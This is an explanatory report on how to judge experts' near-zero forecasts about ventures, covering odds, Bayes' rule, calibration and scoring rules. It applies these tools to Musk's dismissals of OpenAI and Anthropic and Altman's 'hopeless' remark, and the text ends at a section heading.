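# How Well Experts Judge That a Technology Venture Has Almost No Chance

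## What a near-zero forecast is and how one is judged

In September 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds AI models, said that "winning was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic", a competing lab. By July 2026 he had conceded being "clearly wrong", according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). Experts, rivals and investors often make statements like this about young companies and unproven technical approaches, and most of the ventures do fail. How often is an expert wrong when giving a venture almost no chance, and what should a listener do with the statement?

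In this report, a near-zero forecast is one that puts the probability of an event at about 1% or less. It can be stated in words, as Musk's was about Anthropic, or as a number. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk gave the company a 0 probability of success when he left it in 2018. A dismissal is a near-zero forecast about the success of a particular venture, lab or technical approach. Judging a near-zero forecast takes a few tools from probability and from the study of forecasting, which began in earnest with weather forecasters.

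### Odds, base rates and updating

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, 20% is 1 to 4, 1% is 1 to 99 and 0.1% is 1 to 999. The last two are less than one percentage point apart, but their odds differ by a factor of about ten. An expert who says 0.1% when the evidence supports 1% makes as large an error, in odds, as someone who gives a fair coin a 91% chance of landing heads.

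Forecasters usually start with a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a class of similar cases, called the reference class. Most of the difficulty is in choosing that class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives an example. Of the 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000, about 2.4 million died during the year, so a randomly chosen American had a 0.87% chance of dying. Among the 16.6 million who were 75 or older, 1.36 million died, which is 8.2%. Both figures are correct, and an 80-year-old belongs to both classes, but only the first figure is a near-zero forecast. Choosing a class is harder for startups. An AI lab belongs to the class of new companies, the class of companies with venture funding, and perhaps the class of labs whose founders had already built a leading model somewhere else. That last class is probably the most relevant,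 but it is so small that it hardly yields a rate.

Bayes' rule describes how a base rate should change when evidence comes in. In odds form it is one multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In the mortality example, the evidence is that the person is 75 or older. About 57% of the people who died were that old, compared with about 5.6% of those who survived, so the ratio is roughly 10. Multiplying the old odds of dying, 1 to 114, by 10 gives about 1 to 11, which matches the earlier 8.2%.

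Now take a startup with a 1% chance of success, or odds of 1 to 99. It signs a large customer, and suppose that such contracts are four times as common among startups that go on to succeed as among those that fail. The odds become 4 to 99, a probability of 3.9%. That is good news for the startup, which will still most likely fail. Evidence would need a likelihood ratio of 99 to bring it to an even chance. Two investors who disagree about the starting figure can still agree on the ratio: one who began at 0.1% should also multiply the odds by four. (Only someone who began at exactly zero has nothing to multiply.)

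### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is well calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about a tenth of the events called 10% likely happen. Overconfidence is a failure of calibration in which the stated probabilities lie closer to 0 or 100% than the outcomes justify. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) measured the calibration of 2,860 volunteers who made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions about world events over three years. On average, the volunteers were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely and were right 63.3% of the time, so they were slightly overconfident but otherwise well calibrated.

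A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be uninformative. Moore and colleagues give the example of a city where half the days are rainy and a weather forecaster there whose daily forecast never changes from 50%. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Similarly, if ten of 1,000 startups succeed, an analyst who gives each one a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help an investor pick out the ten. *On Individual Risk* (2014) therefore treats overall calibration as a minimal "sanity check". Forecasts that fail it are discredited, but a forecaster with perfect foresight and one who knows only the average both pass.

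The analyst who forecasts 1% for everything lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. One common measure of it appears in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a test of an AI model's forecasts of which mathematical conjectures it could settle. The measure is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counted as half. Guesswork scores 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking scores 1. The analyst's forecasts are all tied, so they score exactly 0.5.

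Accuracy alone is a poor measure of skill here, because someone who predicts that all 1,000 startups will fail is right 99% of the time if 10 succeed. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) points out that the rarer an event becomes, the less accuracy depends on the ability to spot it. A venture capitalist who boasts of having been right about nearly every company that failed may simply have rejected almost every company.

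### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting researchers grade probabilities with scoring rules that reward both calibration and discrimination. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a rule that did not reward weather forecasters for "playing the system". The Brier score, in its most common form today, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and 0.2² = 0.04 if it does not.

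The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The same 20% forecast scores 1.61 if the event happens and 0.22 if it does not. Lower is again better, though some sites reverse the sign.

| Stated probability | Odds | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, event does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
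| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 0.980 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.010 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | 0.001 |

Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes the probability is q but states p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The stated probability affects only the first term, which is zero only when p equals q.

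*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) notes that proper rules can disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters is better, even with unlimited data. It also reports that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. The choice matters a good deal for near-zero forecasts. Suppose an expert gives a 1% chance to each venture in a class where 5% succeed. Compared with a forecast of 5%, this worsens the expected Brier score by about 3% and the expected logarithmic score by about 21%. The last two rows of the table show the same pattern. When a dismissed venture succeeds, having said 0.1% instead of 1% barely changes the Brier score but worsens the logarithmic score by 2.3. When the venture fails, the bolder forecast improves the logarithmic score by only 0.009, a trade that Metaculus'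 *Scores FAQ* warns users about.

A forecaster can therefore have a good average Brier score and still judge long shots poorly. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a test in which half the questions have a 50% base rate and half have a 5% base rate. A forecaster who is perfect on the rare events but forecasts 50% on the other questions averages about 0.125. A second forecaster has no insight into the rare events but does somewhat better than chance on the other questions, and gets a better (lower) average of about 0.10.

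Paleka and colleagues also show that a better-calibrated forecast can be less useful. Suppose a conclave of 100 cardinals elects one of them pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. One of the five front-runners won, a rate of 20% against a forecast of 10%, so the second forecaster is worse calibrated but clearly more useful. The second forecaster also does better on both the Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099 on average) and the logarithmic score (0.032 against 0.056), where lower is better. An expert on startups should likewise try to tell the front-runners from the rest, and a dismissal is useful only if it helps do that.

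### Why one outcome settles so little

An expert who gave a lab a 1% chance of success may have been right even if the lab succeeded, since events with a 1% chance happen one time in a hundred. The success is still evidence against the expert, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that the expert is careless, meaning that ventures the expert puts at 1% really succeed 10% of the time. A success is ten times as probable if the expert is careless as if the 1% forecasts are accurate, so it raises the listener's 5% to about 34%. The listener should then be more suspicious, but still think the expert is probably not careless. A failure lowers the 5% only to 4.6%.

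Even that holds only if the listener picked the case before knowing how it ended. Suppose experts dismiss 200 ventures, each with a true 1% chance of success. On average, two would succeed, and the probability that none does is 0.99^200, or about 13%. So even if all 200 forecasts were exactly right, there is about an 87% chance that at least one dismissed venture succeeds and becomes a well-known story about a foolish expert.

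The same arithmetic makes it hard to detect an overconfident expert. If 200 ventures each had a true 1% chance of success, there would be five or more successes only about 5% of the time, so five successes would be a fair reason to doubt a 1% forecast. But if the true chance were 3%, three times the forecast, there would still be four or fewer successes about 28% of the time. These figures assume that the ventures succeed or fail independently. They are not fully independent, because a boom helps many AI companies at once and a crash hurts many at once, so the number of successes will vary more than these figures suggest.

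Testing smaller probabilities takes far more cases. Two hundred ventures with a true 0.1% chance would produce no success at all about 82% of the time. Earthquake forecasters face this problem constantly, and *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) tests whether scores can tell a correct forecast of 0.1% from a rival one using between 2,000 and 20,000 cases. No expert has dismissed 2,000 AI labs, so in practice the record has to be pooled from many speakers. A pooled record is evidence about near-zero forecasts in general, but much weaker evidence about any one speaker.

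Timing can distort the pooled record too. A claim that a company will not turn a profit within ten years can be refuted in year three but cannot be confirmed until year ten. Anyone who counts only the settled cases in year three will find that every dismissal was wrong. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measures a milder version of this on Metaculus, using 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 events. Only 35 of those events were scheduled to end after the researchers collected the data, and they were included because they had settled early. Including them raised the apparent frequency of events, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. That is an average over forecasts of every size, but it is larger than a 1% forecast itself. A fair count would leave out every dismissal whose deadline has not yet passed, including those already refuted.

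### The three things a listener needs to know

Calibration is whether an expert's number is right on average. Judging it requires a long record, probably one that includes other people's forecasts as well as the expert's own. Discrimination is whether the expert dismisses the right ventures. An expert can do badly on one and well on the other. For example, if the ventures an expert puts at 1% succeed 4% of the time and the ones they favor succeed 30% of the time, the 1% is too low, but the expert is still good at telling weak ventures from strong ones. A listener can raise the number and keep the ranking. That doesn't work with an analyst who says 1% about everything, because giving every venture the same number doesn't rank them.

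Whether an error in the forecast matters also depends on the decision and its costs. In a February 2016 email that OpenAI later published, Musk told its founders that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". This could be true even if most competitors fail, because it is a claim about which mistake does more harm. Suppose a firm can spend $10,000 now to avoid a $2 million loss if a dismissed rival succeeds. It breaks even at a probability of 0.5%, so it should spend the money if the rival's chance is 1% but not if it is 0.1%. A bank that lends only to companies more likely than not to survive would reject the same rival at 0.1%, 1% or 10%.

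## Working out what a dismissal claims

A probability can only be scored against something that either happens or doesn't, and most dismissals are too vague for that. People say that a company is "hopeless" or will never "win", often in conversation or an angry email, and the version that reaches a listener is usually missing a few words. The first step is to rewrite the statement so that it specifies an outcome, a deadline, a condition and a probability. The listener can then ask what the speaker stood to gain.

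### The four parts

The outcome should be an event that two people could agree had happened even if they disagree about the company. For example, "It will have one of the five best scores on a named test" meets this standard, but "It will matter" is too vague.

A dismissal without a deadline can be proved wrong at any time, but it can't be proved right while the venture survives, because the venture might still succeed. Sometimes the speaker's argument contains a time span that the listener can use as a deadline. Otherwise the listener has to choose one and remember that the speaker didn't set it.

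The condition is whatever the speaker took as given. It may be stated with a word like "without" or "unless", or implied by the question the speaker was answering. The forecast can be judged only if the condition is met. Suppose an investor says that a startup will fail unless it replaces its chief executive, and the startup does replace him. The forecast was about what would happen if he stayed, so it can't be judged right or wrong by whether the startup then thrives or goes bankrupt.

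A probability stated in a dismissal is easy to copy. If the dismissal uses only a word such as "hopeless", it is better to keep the word for now, because converting it into a percentage too early hides how vague it was.

Here are three well-known dismissals, rewritten from their fullest wording.

| Dismissal | Outcome | Deadline | Condition | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk on OpenAI, December 2018 | Being "relevant" to Google and its AI lab DeepMind | None | No "dramatic change in execution and resources" | 0%, "Not 1%" |
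| Elon Musk on Anthropic, September 2025 | "Winning" | None | None | Zero, by implication |
| Sam Altman on Indian startups, June 2023 | Competing with OpenAI on training foundation models | None | Three engineers and $10 million | None ("totally hopeless", then "pretty hopeless") |

None of the three has a deadline, and only one has a number. Two of them have a condition, which most retellings leave out.

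### What the speaker stood to gain

An expert's motive for dismissing a venture changes how much a listener should learn from the dismissal, but it doesn't make the dismissal false. Suppose a venture has a 5% chance of success, and a disinterested expert dismisses 60% of the ventures that go on to fail but only 10% of those that succeed. This expert is a sixth as likely to dismiss a venture that will succeed as one that will fail. With that likelihood ratio, a dismissal lowers the chance of success from 5% to about 0.9%. A rival who wants to scare off the venture's investors might dismiss 80% of the failures and 60% of the successes, so a dismissal from the rival lowers the chance only to 3.8%.

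Rivals shouldn't be ignored, though, because they often know more than anyone else about what a project costs and who is good at it. A rival who dismisses some competitors but takes others seriously can be worth listening to. A dismissal deserves less weight if the speaker would have made it regardless of the venture's merits.

Some people who dismiss a project can also help make it fail. A main donor who says that a project will fail may be about to stop donating. Such a forecast is partly an announcement of what the speaker may do, so it deserves more weight for as long as the speaker has the power to affect the outcome.

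### Musk's 0% for OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, with Musk as co-chair and a donor. By 2017 its leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing. According to OpenAI's timeline, which it published while Musk was suing it, Musk agreed that it needed a for-profit company, then asked for a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the chief executive post. The other founders refused, and he stopped funding them. He then proposed that OpenAI join Tesla, his carmaker.

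The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* include the emails from the following year. On 31 January 2018 Musk told the founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". That night Andrej Karpathy, who ran AI at Tesla, sent him the case for this view. Karpathy argued that Google could easily pay for research on a scale that OpenAI could not, since DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, before computing costs, and Google's parent company had earned about $20 billion that year. Google could also copy anything that OpenAI published. Karpathy thought that turning OpenAI into a business would probably attract a lot of investment, but that building a product would distract the researchers and might never bring it up to Google's scale. He preferred that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla as its "cash cow". He expected attachments to other large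 companies, such as Apple or Amazon, to fail because the companies were too different, and he could see nothing else that might reach Google-scale capital "within a decade".

Musk forwarded this to the founders and said he agreed. He wrote that only Tesla could hope to "hold a candle to Google", and that even Tesla's chance of becoming a counterweight was small: "It just isn't zero." He left the board that February. On 26 December 2018 he wrote again, giving the 0% in the table. He added that raising several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

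#### How the condition got lost

The email became famous through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in the spring of 2026. By then several versions were circulating. In its first post about the dispute, in March 2024, OpenAI said Musk had put its probability of success at 0 when he left, with no condition. Quartz (2026) kept the condition, reporting testimony by Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that OpenAI would not matter "absent a wholesale overhaul". Arab News' *Musk ‘wanted 90 percent’ of OpenAI, Altman tells feisty tech titan trial* quoted Altman as recalling a "zero percent — not one percent — chance of success". The American Bazaar (2026) gave the chance as zero "without him", meaning Musk.

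These are different forecasts. "Relevant to Google" has become "success", which a smaller company could achieve in its own niche. A company can also overhaul itself without Musk, as OpenAI did, so events could refute the last version without refuting the original.

#### Never tested, or refuted?

The case that Musk's forecast was never tested rests on events in 2019. On 6 March, ten weeks after the email, Altman told Musk that OpenAI had created a "capped-profit" company, which limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their money. He added that it had closed a first funding round and was discussing a multi-billion-dollar investment. In July Microsoft announced that it would invest $1 billion. In the draft announcement that Altman sent to Musk, OpenAI conceded much of Musk's diagnosis, saying that it expected to need many billions of dollars and had not been able to raise that much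 as a nonprofit. If the new structure and funding were a dramatic change in resources, Musk's condition was not met and his 0% was never tested, and his email could even be called good advice that OpenAI took.

The case for "refuted" is that OpenAI's change was smaller than the one Musk had said it needed. He had specified "billions per year", and OpenAI's new funding was one billion dollars. Microsoft's much larger commitment, which news reports put at $10 billion over several years, came in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT had alarmed Google. OpenAI was clearly relevant before it had the money that Musk thought it needed "immediately". On execution, the draft announcement told readers, "Our day-to-day work remains the same."

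The condition itself is also a problem. Any laboratory of about 100 people that grows into a rival of Google will have changed dramatically along the way. If every such change means the forecast no longer applies, then no success could have counted against Musk, and a listener in 2018 would have learned very little from the 0%.

The February 2018 email is easier to judge because OpenAI met its condition by staying out of Tesla. Musk called Tesla the only path with any hope, which implied that every other path had no chance. OpenAI attached itself to Microsoft instead, and by May 2026 it was worth $852 billion, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). That is slightly more than the $800 billion Karpathy gave as Google's value in 2018, although Google has grown several times over since. Musk was wrong that the other paths had no chance. His forecast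 that the Tesla route had a small but nonzero chance was never tested, because nobody took that route.

For the December email, "never tested" is probably the fairer verdict on the 0% itself, if only because "dramatic change" is so vague. But a person deciding in 2018 whether to take OpenAI seriously needed a different number, the chance that it would become relevant by any route:

chance of relevance = (chance of a dramatic change × chance of relevance after it) + (chance of no change × chance of relevance without it)

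Musk's email set only the last of these to zero. If the chance of a dramatic change was 20%, and the chance of relevance after one was 25%, the total chance of relevance was still 5%. Those figures are invented, but Musk had reasons not to put the chance of a dramatic change near zero. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, had told him in January that there was a "very large appetite" among investors. In March Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, reported that four or five large companies wanted to invest. Nine days before the 0% email, Altman had mentioned a deal to move OpenAI's computing to Microsoft. Reading the email as "OpenAI has no chance" leaves out the possibility of relevance after a dramatic change, which turned out to matter.

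#### Musk's motives

Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and then to merge it into his own company, so a forecast of certain failure helped his case. Karpathy's agreement was not independent support, since he also worked for Tesla. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's lawyer pressed Musk on having helped to recruit Karpathy from OpenAI while Musk was on its board. Robertson (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, described messages in which Musk gave OpenAI essentially no chance, particularly if he focused on AI at Tesla, so his forecast depended partly on his own plans.

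But Musk does seem to have believed it. The emails were private, and in the last one he wrote that he hoped he was wrong. The Verge (2026) published an email in which he told Gabe Newell, the head of the games company Valve, that he had lost confidence that OpenAI could find the resources, and that he hoped Tesla had at least a "dark horse chance". He also turned down the chance to invest in OpenAI in 2019, which suggests he was sincere, though Altman's explanation, in The American Bazaar, is that Musk would no longer invest in startups he didn't control. Someone can easily have a strong motive to dismiss a venture and also believe the dismissal, and a listener should discount it by about the same amount whether or not the speaker believes it.

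### Musk on Anthropic

Musk's September 2025 statement about Anthropic has no condition, which should make it easier to test, but the outcome is hard to determine. His retraction in July 2026 began "I was clearly wrong about Anthropic" and went on, "They are obviously currently the leader in AI." Yet leading in July is not the same as winning, and there is no agreed point at which a company has won.

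The Washington Examiner reported that, at the time of the retraction, three Anthropic models topped a ranking by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, and that Musk's new model, Grok 4.5, came next. If winning means having the best model, Anthropic was ahead, but a new release could change that within weeks. Roytburg's *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (2026) quotes an analyst who put Anthropic on course for more than $40 billion a year in revenue in May 2026, against less than $1 billion for Grok. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) gave the company's valuation as $380 billion in February 2026 and expected one closer to $900 billion by May. A valuation is a forecast by investors, though, and they can be wrong.

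By winning, Musk may have meant being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most things people can. At the trial he called his own lab, xAI, one of several companies working towards AGI and said it would probably not win the race. Nobody had won by the time of the retraction, and Anthropic may yet lose. In that sense, most dismissals of a single company come true. With five serious contenders and one winner, someone who dismisses all five will be right about four.

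It is too early to say whether Musk was wrong about the outcome, unless winning only means leading for a while. He was wrong about the probability, because a company that can become the leader within ten months had some chance of winning all along. He also can't really have believed the chance was exactly zero, as he stated, since no evidence can change a probability of exactly zero and he changed his mind after a couple of model releases.

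His interests changed in between. In September 2025 he owned a direct competitor. In February 2026, when Anthropic announced its $380 billion valuation, he called it "misanthropic", according to Axios. In May his rocket company SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, leased Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Grok's users had never used its full capacity, and Anthropic was short of computing because its revenue and usage were growing far faster than planned. eWeek's *Elon Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It AI Leader* (2026) reports from SpaceX's share-sale filing that Anthropic will pay about $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and that either side can leave on 90 days' notice. That comes to $15 billion a year, several times the $3 billion to $4 billion that Roytburg's analyst had estimated when the companies announced the deal.

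By July, Anthropic, which Musk had dismissed, was a very large customer of his, so his praise deserves some skepticism, just as his dismissal did. But the praise also went against another of his interests, because he conceded Anthropic's lead in the same week that he launched Grok 4.5. Such concessions are usually more credible than boasts. In this case a listener hardly needs to weigh the two interests, since the Artificial Analysis ranking independently supports the retraction.

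A speaker may control the outcome he predicts, as the exchange that prompted the retraction shows. An X user had claimed that Musk could "kill" Anthropic by cutting off its computing, and Musk replied that he wouldn't. According to Roytburg, Musk had earlier written that SpaceX could take the computers back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, though it is unclear whether the contract contains such a clause. If he predicted Anthropic's failure again while it depended on his data centre, that prediction would deserve more attention than his first.

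### Altman in New Delhi

At an event in New Delhi in June 2023, Altman said in answer to a question that "it's totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", the large general-purpose models on which products like ChatGPT run. That part of his answer was widely shared. When the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and its low training cost became world news, people shared the clip again to mock him.

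Sam Altman was answering a question from Rajan Anandan, an investor who had run Google's business in India. NDTV (2023) printed the question without a budget, as one about where an Indian team should start if it wanted to build something substantial. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman said startups with only $10 million were 'totally hopeless'* (2025) gives a fuller version, in which Anandan asked whether three very clever engineers with $10 million, "not $100M", could do it. Altman replied that "the way this works is we're going to tell you" that it is hopeless. He then said that they shouldn't try, that "it's your job to try anyway", and that he believed both. He finished by calling it "pretty hopeless".

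Altman's opening words make the answer a half-joking description of what established companies always tell newcomers and what newcomers should do about it. The next day, DailyAI reported, he complained that people had taken the answer out of context, because the question was about competing on $10 million. He had an obvious reason to soften the remark by then, but the recording confirms what he said about the budget. He added that the better question was what a startup could do that nobody had done before.

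A venture can also be almost hopeless and still worth trying. If a $10 million attempt has a 1% chance of creating a company worth $2 billion, its expected value is $20 million, twice what it costs. At 0.1%, the expected value is $2 million, and the attempt is a bad bet unless the team gets something else out of it.

#### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

Much of the mockery depended on DeepSeek's published cost of $5.6 million, which seemed to fit comfortably into Anandan's budget. The figure is for DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 was built, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report (2024)* explains the calculation. The main training run used 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and took 180,000 chip-hours per trillion, or about 2.66 million chip-hours. Two later stages added 119,000 and 5,000, bringing the total to 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. At an assumed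 rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

DeepSeek's reported cost for V3 is believable for one training run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics (2025)* applied standard training-cost formulas to a model of V3's size and estimated about 2.5 million hours of computing, close to what DeepSeek reported. Its dollar estimate was lower, at $2.9 million, mainly because it assumed cheaper computing.

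But according to the V3 report, the figure leaves out earlier research and the trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out the price of the equipment. DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 chips, which would cost about $61 million at an illustrative $30,000 each. A team with $10 million could in principle have rented the hours for the final run, but it would have needed to know in advance exactly which run to do. DeepSeek found that out with the money and staff of a laboratory owned by a hedge fund. So DeepSeek doesn't test Altman's claim about three engineers with $10 million. Tech Mahindra, an Indian company, doesn't test it either. Its chief executive publicly accepted Altman's "challenge" and the company built an Indian language model for less than $5 million, according to Wadhwa's *Breaking Myths About India's AI Capabilities*, but building a model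 is much easier than competing with OpenAI.

#### If the budget is dropped

Leaving out the budget turns the claim into a broader one, that nobody new could compete with OpenAI on foundation models. Later events count against that broader claim, but how strongly depends on what "compete" means.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 and judged it about eight months behind the best American models (CAISI 2026). On the tests DeepSeek had chosen for its own report, the gap looked more like two months. CAISI had settled on its tests before it saw the results. V4 was cheaper on five of seven tests than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in price and ability. In September DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, which anyone can download and use commercially. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input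 rate*, thought the early outside evidence pointed to better value for money but not to a clear lead in ability.

The gap in ability has narrowed as well. *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis of LiveBench, a public ranking. V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model, a gap of 3%, compared with 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. However, only three of the top 15 models were Chinese, and the analyst warned that Chinese labs may struggle to make money whatever their rank. One ranking is also weaker evidence than CAISI's tests, some of which no developer could have trained on. DeepSeek is a serious competitor on price and not far behind on quality, which is hard to reconcile with "hopeless".

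Altman conceded part of this. In January 2025 he called R1 impressive for its price. Back in India the next month, Storyboard18 reported, he said that staying at the frontier with pre-trained models was still expensive, but that the newer reasoning models were "doable", though not cheap. His original remark could discourage rivals, and it supported the idea that only companies with billions of dollars could build such models, which is useful to someone raising billions. But he was answering a question about a budget far too small for the job, and a disinterested engineer might well have given the same answer.

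### Why famous mistakes cannot measure calibration

These three confident dismissals all looked embarrassing within a few years, but they don't measure how often experts are wrong, and adding more cases of the same kind wouldn't help.

Suppose experts dismiss 1,000 ventures, giving each a 1% chance, and are exactly right, so ten succeed. Success makes people look up old quotations, so all ten of those dismissals become famous, while people remember perhaps five of the 990 that proved correct. Someone who collects every remembered dismissal will find 15, ten of them wrong, and may conclude that experts who see no chance are wrong two times out of three. Now suppose the experts are careless and give each venture a 1% chance when 5% succeed. The collector will find 50 wrong dismissals and about five correct ones, so 91% are wrong. Both collections make the experts look bad, although the first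 group is perfectly calibrated and the second is wrong five times as often as it should be. If the collector keeps only the mistakes, the share of wrong dismissals is 100% for both groups.

The distortion works like a likelihood ratio:

odds of a mistake among remembered dismissals = true odds × (share of mistakes remembered ÷ share of correct dismissals remembered)

In the first example the true odds are 1 to 99 and the factor is 198, so the remembered odds are 2 to 1. Dividing the remembered odds by the factor would recover the true odds, but nobody knows the factor, and it surely varies with how famous the speaker is and how spectacular the success was.

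The OpenAI emails show how strong the effect can be. They are public because Musk sued OpenAI and OpenAI published some of them in its defence. If OpenAI had run out of money in 2020, there would have been little to sue over, and the 0% forecast would have been correct but probably still private.

The same email contains another dismissal that almost nobody quotes. Musk compared OpenAI to Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which he called "hopelessly behind SpaceX and getting worse". Blue Origin first reached orbit in January 2025, after a year in which SpaceX had made more than 130 launches. That dismissal has held up well so far, though it came from the owner of SpaceX and has no deadline either. Anyone who scored only the famous half of the email would give Musk one miss, when his record is closer to one hit and one miss, or one hit and one forecast that was never tested.

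Small teams have presumably tried to build foundation models on $10 million or less since 2023 and come nowhere near OpenAI. Each of these failures slightly supports Altman's remark, but there is no list of them.

Famous mistakes are still useful for other purposes. A single success refutes a claim of impossibility, and the emails show in detail how the error arose when Musk dismissed a funding route that was already opening. But calibration depends on how often forecasts come true, so measuring it requires the forgotten cases too. The only dependable way to get them is to record every forecast before anyone knows the outcome, as forecasting tournaments do.

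### A checklist for rewriting a dismissal

1. Find the fullest wording, including the question that the speaker was answering.
2. Write the outcome as something that a critic and a supporter could both check. If a word such as "win" or "compete" has several meanings, write a separate line for each.
3. Add the deadline. If the speaker gave none, choose one and mark it as your own.
4. Write down the condition, then ask how likely it is to hold. If it failed, don't score the forecast.
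5. Copy the number, or the exact words if there is no number.
6. Ask what the speaker gained by saying it, whether they would have said it anyway, and whether they can bring it about.
7. Ask why you have heard of it. If the answer is that it turned out wrong, leave it out of any count of how often such forecasts fail.

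## How often "impossible" events have happened

Several groups of researchers have collected many judgments, kept all of them, and checked the most confident ones against the facts. Depending on the study, about 12% to 30% of the things that people called impossible or nearly impossible turned out to be true or happened. That is far above the 1% or less that a near-zero forecast implies. But the people in these studies answered questions about general knowledge, security or politics, not about companies.

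### Certainty about facts

The best-known laboratory experiments are in Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Knowing with Certainty* (1977). Volunteers answered general-knowledge questions, which researchers can score without waiting for events, and stated the probability that an answer was correct. Answers they gave a probability of 0 were correct 20 to 30% of the time.

On a percentage scale, the strongest claims all fall between 99% and 100%, so in a second experiment the researchers asked for odds, which have no upper limit. When volunteers gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right only 90% of the time, which justifies odds of 9 to 1. They seem to have meant what they said, because they were also willing to stake money on their judgments.

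These were members of the public with no reason to have practised, so professionals might do better. Friedman tested this in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* with 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. They were students at four military colleges between 2015 and 2023, and nearly everyone in most classes took part. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. They made more than 60,000 estimates, about 2,500 of them forecasts and the rest judgments about current facts.

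Statements that the officials considered 90% likely were true 58% of the time, and statements they considered 10% likely were true 32% of the time. They answered 0% or 100% in 6,835 cases, roughly one in seven of their numerical answers, and were wrong in more than a quarter of those cases. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question. The officials had some knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but they lost the benefit by overstating their certainty. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better by moving all their answers closer to 50%.

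Some of the officials answered in words, using a list that the US intelligence agencies recommend. When they said there was a "remote chance" that a statement was true, it was true 12% of the time. When they said it was "almost certain", which expresses the same degree of confidence, it was false 32% of the time. The officials were better at ruling things out than at confirming them. Friedman found a related pattern by splitting the officials at random and asking each half one of two opposite questions, such as whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS or ISIS more than Boko Haram. The two answers should add up to 100%, but on average they added up to 110%. People tend to believe the statement they are asked about. This tendency makes an expert more likely to dismiss a company when asked "Is this company doomed?" than when asked "Will this company succeed?"

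Friedman's survey measures quick reactions from officials who had little at stake, and an intelligence report normally takes much longer than a survey answer. However, the officials were even more overconfident in their forecasts than in their judgments about facts, though the forecasting questions may have been harder. Many dismissals of companies are also quick reactions, including Altman's reply to an audience question in New Delhi.

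### Experts forecasting politics

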